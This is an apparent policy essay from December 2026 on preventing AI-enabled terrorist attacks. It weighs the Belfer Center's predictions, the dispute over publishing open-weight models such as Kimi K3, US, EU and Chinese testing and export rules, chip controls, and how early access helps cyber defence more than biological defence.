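The Belfer Center published its paper on AI-enabled terrorism on 15 October 2026. It ends with nine predictions, intended to be falsifiable, about how the first major attack of this kind may happen. Stephen Casper, a co-author, set out the main expectations in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

The paper considers cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and counts one as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards, because he thinks a closed model with all the best safeguards is very hard to misuse consistently. He says there are credible risks within months, or a year or two, "if not now". He forecast that by around Christmas 2026 an open-weight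 model might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last forecast is the easiest to test, since outsiders can give the models the same tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had already come close to an earlier version of Mythos in one test of attacks on a web browser, but one test doesn't show that the models are equally capable in general. The forecast about timing is much harder to refute, because there may have been a credible risk even if no major attack happens by 2028.

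A fair test of the prediction about the type of model also needs ratings of each developer's safeguards from before the attack. Without them, people would naturally conclude after an attack with a closed model that its safeguards had been poor, and the prediction would be judged correct whichever model was used. With them, the prediction would fail if the attackers had used a closed model whose safeguards experts had rated highly.

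A major attack could also fall outside these categories. Former Boko Haram members talked about bombs and drones, and an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. An AI-assisted bombing could easily injure more than 50 people without showing whether the Belfer predictions were right.

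Investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers had used. They might be able to identify a hosted model from the developer's records. But if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machine and then destroyed the machine, investigators might never identify the model, and perhaps nobody would learn that the attackers had used AI.

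## What governments and developers can still control

Some offenders will have capable models without safeguards whatever governments do, because nobody can recall the copies on private computers. But governments and developers still influence what the next models can do, who gets them first and how well likely victims can defend themselves. They argued about most of these controls in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model.

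### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration considered acting against open-weight models, including by sanctioning Chinese developers it accused of distillation.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outsiders can examine an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways they can't detect. They also argued that competition would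 lower prices and save customers from depending on one supplier. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not.

In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield Anthropic from competition but do nothing about misuse, because a ban on legitimate businesses is unlikely to cover criminals or hostile states. The same objection applies to a bill that would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices. It might protect the agencies from flaws in those models, but it would not affect anyone else's use of them.

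Amodei also asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation.

The two sides were closer than much of the argument suggested, since both opposed a ban and supported targeted action against unlawful copying. They mainly disagreed about whether wide access to a capable model helps defenders more than attackers. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it. But nobody can read billions of weights and repair a flaw as a programmer can with source code, and a repaired model doesn't replace the copy an offender keeps. That month's break-in at Hugging Face gave the signatories a better argument, because closed models had refused to help the investigators.

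Critics saw commercial motives on both sides. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the companies missing from the original letter would gain most from a crackdown. White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He considers distillation a form of learning and finds Anthropic's complaints about it hypocritical, because the company paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also thinks restrictions would lead the rest of the world to build on foreign tools.

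Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia also sells the chips that people need to run open ones. Profit alone doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI signed, though they signed only after their absence drew attention. Nor does it explain why Amodei rejected a ban that would have helped his company, although the chip controls he prefers would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

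### Testing before release

Testing before release is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. A test can keep a careful developer from publishing something dangerous by accident, but it doesn't stop one that skips the test or publishes despite the result.

In the United States, testing is officially voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, tells government agencies to design secret tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model dangerous only in biology would apparently not qualify, since the tests concern hacking. Developers may give the government access to a covered model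 for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence.

The order is a weaker version of a draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or reveal who took part. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model passed or what passing requires.

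The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once they are published. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies about this exemption at a private meeting on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models. Even without the exemption, a voluntary programme could not have forced Moonshot to submit Kimi K3. American officials can download and test a published model without its developer's permission, as they did with GLM-5.2, but by then they can only use the results to warn defenders.

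Testing delays releases. If a closed model is four months ahead of open-weight ones, a 30-day review uses up a quarter of that lead. The delay matters less if defenders use the model during the review, and competitors can't distil the model until they can query it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objects that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a law could require testing and let experts update the tests.

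Members of Congress have proposed several such laws. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. The Act would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a covered model. The review would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

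Three other proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so American companies may have less freedom to refuse a review than the word "voluntary" implies.

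None of these bills could stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China would have to agree to it.

### The decision to publish weights

The European Union already has binding rules for open-weight models. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning it could have a large effect on public safety, security or society. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source models below this level can be exempt from some of the paperwork, but those with systemic risk get no exemption. Their developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although protection against theft does little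 once anyone can download the weights.

The rules cover foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, including as a download. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, though developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act doesn't ban publishing weights, and its effect depends largely on how strictly the Commission judges a developer's efforts to reduce risk.

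A threshold based on compute can miss efficient models. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 but used only an estimated 58% of the threshold amount of compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it knows about the model.

The rules also leave out most people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Kimi K2.5, that much compute would cost about $4 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the person who posts an uncensored version has none of these duties.

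China's government has been less consistent. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping both encouraged openness and called for "security and controllability" (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights and core technology of leading models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out the three criteria, any one of which would be enough:

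- training with at least 10^26 operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached
- at least two trillion weights
- a place in the world's top ten on a major public ranking, which could be for general performance, a special skill or even how much people use the model

The draft rule wouldn't cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, because it exempts technology that is already public. That exemption gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rule becomes final. They could also design models with just under two trillion weights, though a good ranking might still bring those models under the rule.

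The licences were only a proposal, but registration before export became compulsory at once. Registration has not stopped developers from publishing model weights. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process within a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The proposal exempts hosted services, so foreigners could still use even a restricted model through its developer's website. This suits a government that wants to protect its companies' technology and still earn money abroad. The developer could also continue to monitor users.

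Withholding weights altogether would give up the benefits of openness. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, suggests tiered access instead, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the top tier, only verified users with an approved purpose might get the weights. That would preserve some of the research benefits, but every verified user would hold a file that a thief could steal or a disloyal employee could leak.

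### Hosting sites

Hosting sites can make uncensored versions of a published model harder for casual users to find. They can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and strict rules would take useful tools away from security researchers.

A site that hosts models could refuse uncensored versions of any model that independent testers had found dangerous, rather than rely on the maker's description. Hobbyists could still share altered versions of weaker models. This rule would need public test results, which the American framework doesn't provide.

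### Staged access

A developer can also release a closed model to a few chosen users before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026, after finding that the model was very good at spotting weaknesses in software. The June order encourages this practice. Under it, the government and developers choose "trusted partners" together, and officials must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including leading models where appropriate.

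Staged access limits a model to approved users, which keeps out novices and most criminals but not a spy who has stolen a partner's password. It loses its value once another developer releases an equally capable model to the public. That may have taken only about four months for Mythos, judging by GLM-5.3's results on the Chrome browser.

The delay puts organisations that are not on the list at a disadvantage, because they may run the same vulnerable software as the chosen partners but cannot yet check it with the new model. They benefit if the partners find flaws in widely used software and its makers fix them for everyone, but nobody else is likely to check a program that only one hospital uses.

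### Chips and data centres

Chip controls can delay a better successor to Kimi K3 and make it harder to run thousands of copies at once, but they can't remove the model from computers that already have it. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a large part of its computing capacity. American officials also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

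Since 19 November, a binding Commerce Department rule has required licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator may also need a licence before it starts using chips it already owns to supply such companies, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The rule therefore covers some rentals of computing power that earlier rules did not.

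Congress is close to going further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times reports in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that in November the administration was offering comments on the bills but had not endorsed them.

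The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent overseas. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines as tightly as the United States does. A version from the spring gave allies 150 days before the United States would act without them, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Negotiators have since replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement that companies get American permission.

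These controls are expensive for the companies they restrict. Nvidia made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October, and ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 for strict export rules on satellites. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects the same to happen with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

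Huawei's growth is a serious problem for the controls, but Chinese developers still seem short of compute. ChinaTalk reported in October that their largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K3 still came very close to American models, which suggests that limiting compute delays Chinese developers less than this gap implies.

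The chip industry also called tracking "untested" and possibly infeasible. That objection weakened on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips. Tracking would make it harder to fool inspectors with a warehouse of replicas, but it would do little about a criminal who rents 16 chips for an afternoon.

### What is binding in December 2026

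| Measure | Legal force | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Voluntary | Exempts them, according to press reports |
| White House accord with leading companies, September 2026 | Voluntary | No duty on companies that did not sign |
| US rule on overseas data centres | Binding since 19 November | Limits the computing power Chinese developers can rent |
| Three US chip bills | Agreed for the defence bill but not yet law | Would slow the training of new Chinese models |
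| US bills on testing | Proposed | Could let the government block some releases |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since 2 August | Full duties for models with systemic risk |
| Chinese export rules | Registration binding since 16 October, licences proposed | Would probably require a licence to publish the largest new models |

The White House accord relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

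### Using the head start in cyber defence

All of these controls give defenders time, which they have to use. When a closed model becomes good at finding flaws, trusted partners can use it to search common software. The software's makers can then write repairs, called patches, for their customers to install before criminals get an equally capable model. The June order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate this work, so that companies don't all search the same programs and the most dangerous flaws get fixed first.

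Installing the patch is often the slowest part of fixing a flaw. Suppose finding a flaw and writing a patch takes 50 days, and half of the remaining vulnerable organisations then install it every h days. If open-weight models catch up after T days, the share still vulnerable at that point is 0.5^((T − 50)/h). The table uses invented installation speeds.

| When open-weight models catch up | Half install every 30 days | Half install every 60 days | Half install every 180 days |
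|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 months (120 days) | 20% still vulnerable | 45% | 76% |
| After 9 months (270 days) | 0.6% | 8% | 43% |

For the slowest organisations, installing patches three times as fast would help about as much as five more months of delay (45% compared with 43%). Governments can pay for faster installation without help from Moonshot or Beijing. Josh Gottheimer, the congressman behind the American AI Security Act, wants more staff and money for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to help protect hospitals, water systems and electricity grids. Senators have proposed a budget of about $2.68 billion for the agency.

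Patching has limits. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who delays installing it at greater risk. Some old machines get no patches, and a hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner whenever an update arrives.

Some weaknesses also need more than a patch. In early December, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the NSA called for immediate upgrades to encryption standards. Changing the encryption across a country's computers takes much longer than updating one program, and it can't protect data that spies have already copied.

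### Why biology needs more time

Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but producing enough for most of the world took much longer.

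A software company can repair a flaw before anyone attacks because the flaw is already in its product. A vaccine maker usually has to know which disease to prepare for. Then it has to test the vaccine on people, manufacture it and deliver it to each person, whereas a software patch costs almost nothing to copy. A head start of four months, or even nine, could meaningfully improve the security of a web browser but would be far too short to develop and deliver a new vaccine.

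Governments can also prepare for diseases they haven't identified by stocking protective masks and improving ventilation in public buildings. Companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the requested sequence, and Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter screening of this kind. It would stop people who need to order dangerous material from a company that screens, but not those who find a supplier that doesn't or can make the material themselves. It would also delay some legitimate research. If Amodei is right that common materials could be enough for an attack, screening would catch fewer attackers.

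The case for testing a model before publishing its weights is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking. Defenders against hacking can make good use of early access, and some mistakes can be repaired, but biological defences would have to be in place long before the model was available.

### Power in a few hands

Restricting access gives power to whoever decides who gets it. The open letter warns that relying on a small number of closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Staged access also favours the organisations that developers and officials choose, which are likely to include large companies that already have good security teams.

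The power to block a model's release could also be abused, because it would give officials another way to punish a company they disliked. One of the two courts found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic in this spirit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an agency in which AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. Those companies would know the technology well, but they might favour tests that smaller competitors couldn't afford.

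Publishing weights spreads power less widely than its supporters suggest. Anyone can alter Kimi K3, but very few organisations could train its successor, and the public depends on Moonshot to keep publishing. Still, an open model gives customers an alternative if a closed provider raises its prices or cuts them off.

Lawmakers can limit these dangers by applying mandatory tests only to the most capable models, publishing the criteria and letting developers appeal. Amodei has welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models made by startups and universities. The American AI Security Act would set a deadline for reviews, so officials couldn't block a model by never finishing one. The current American framework limits reviews to 30 days, but its criteria remain secret.
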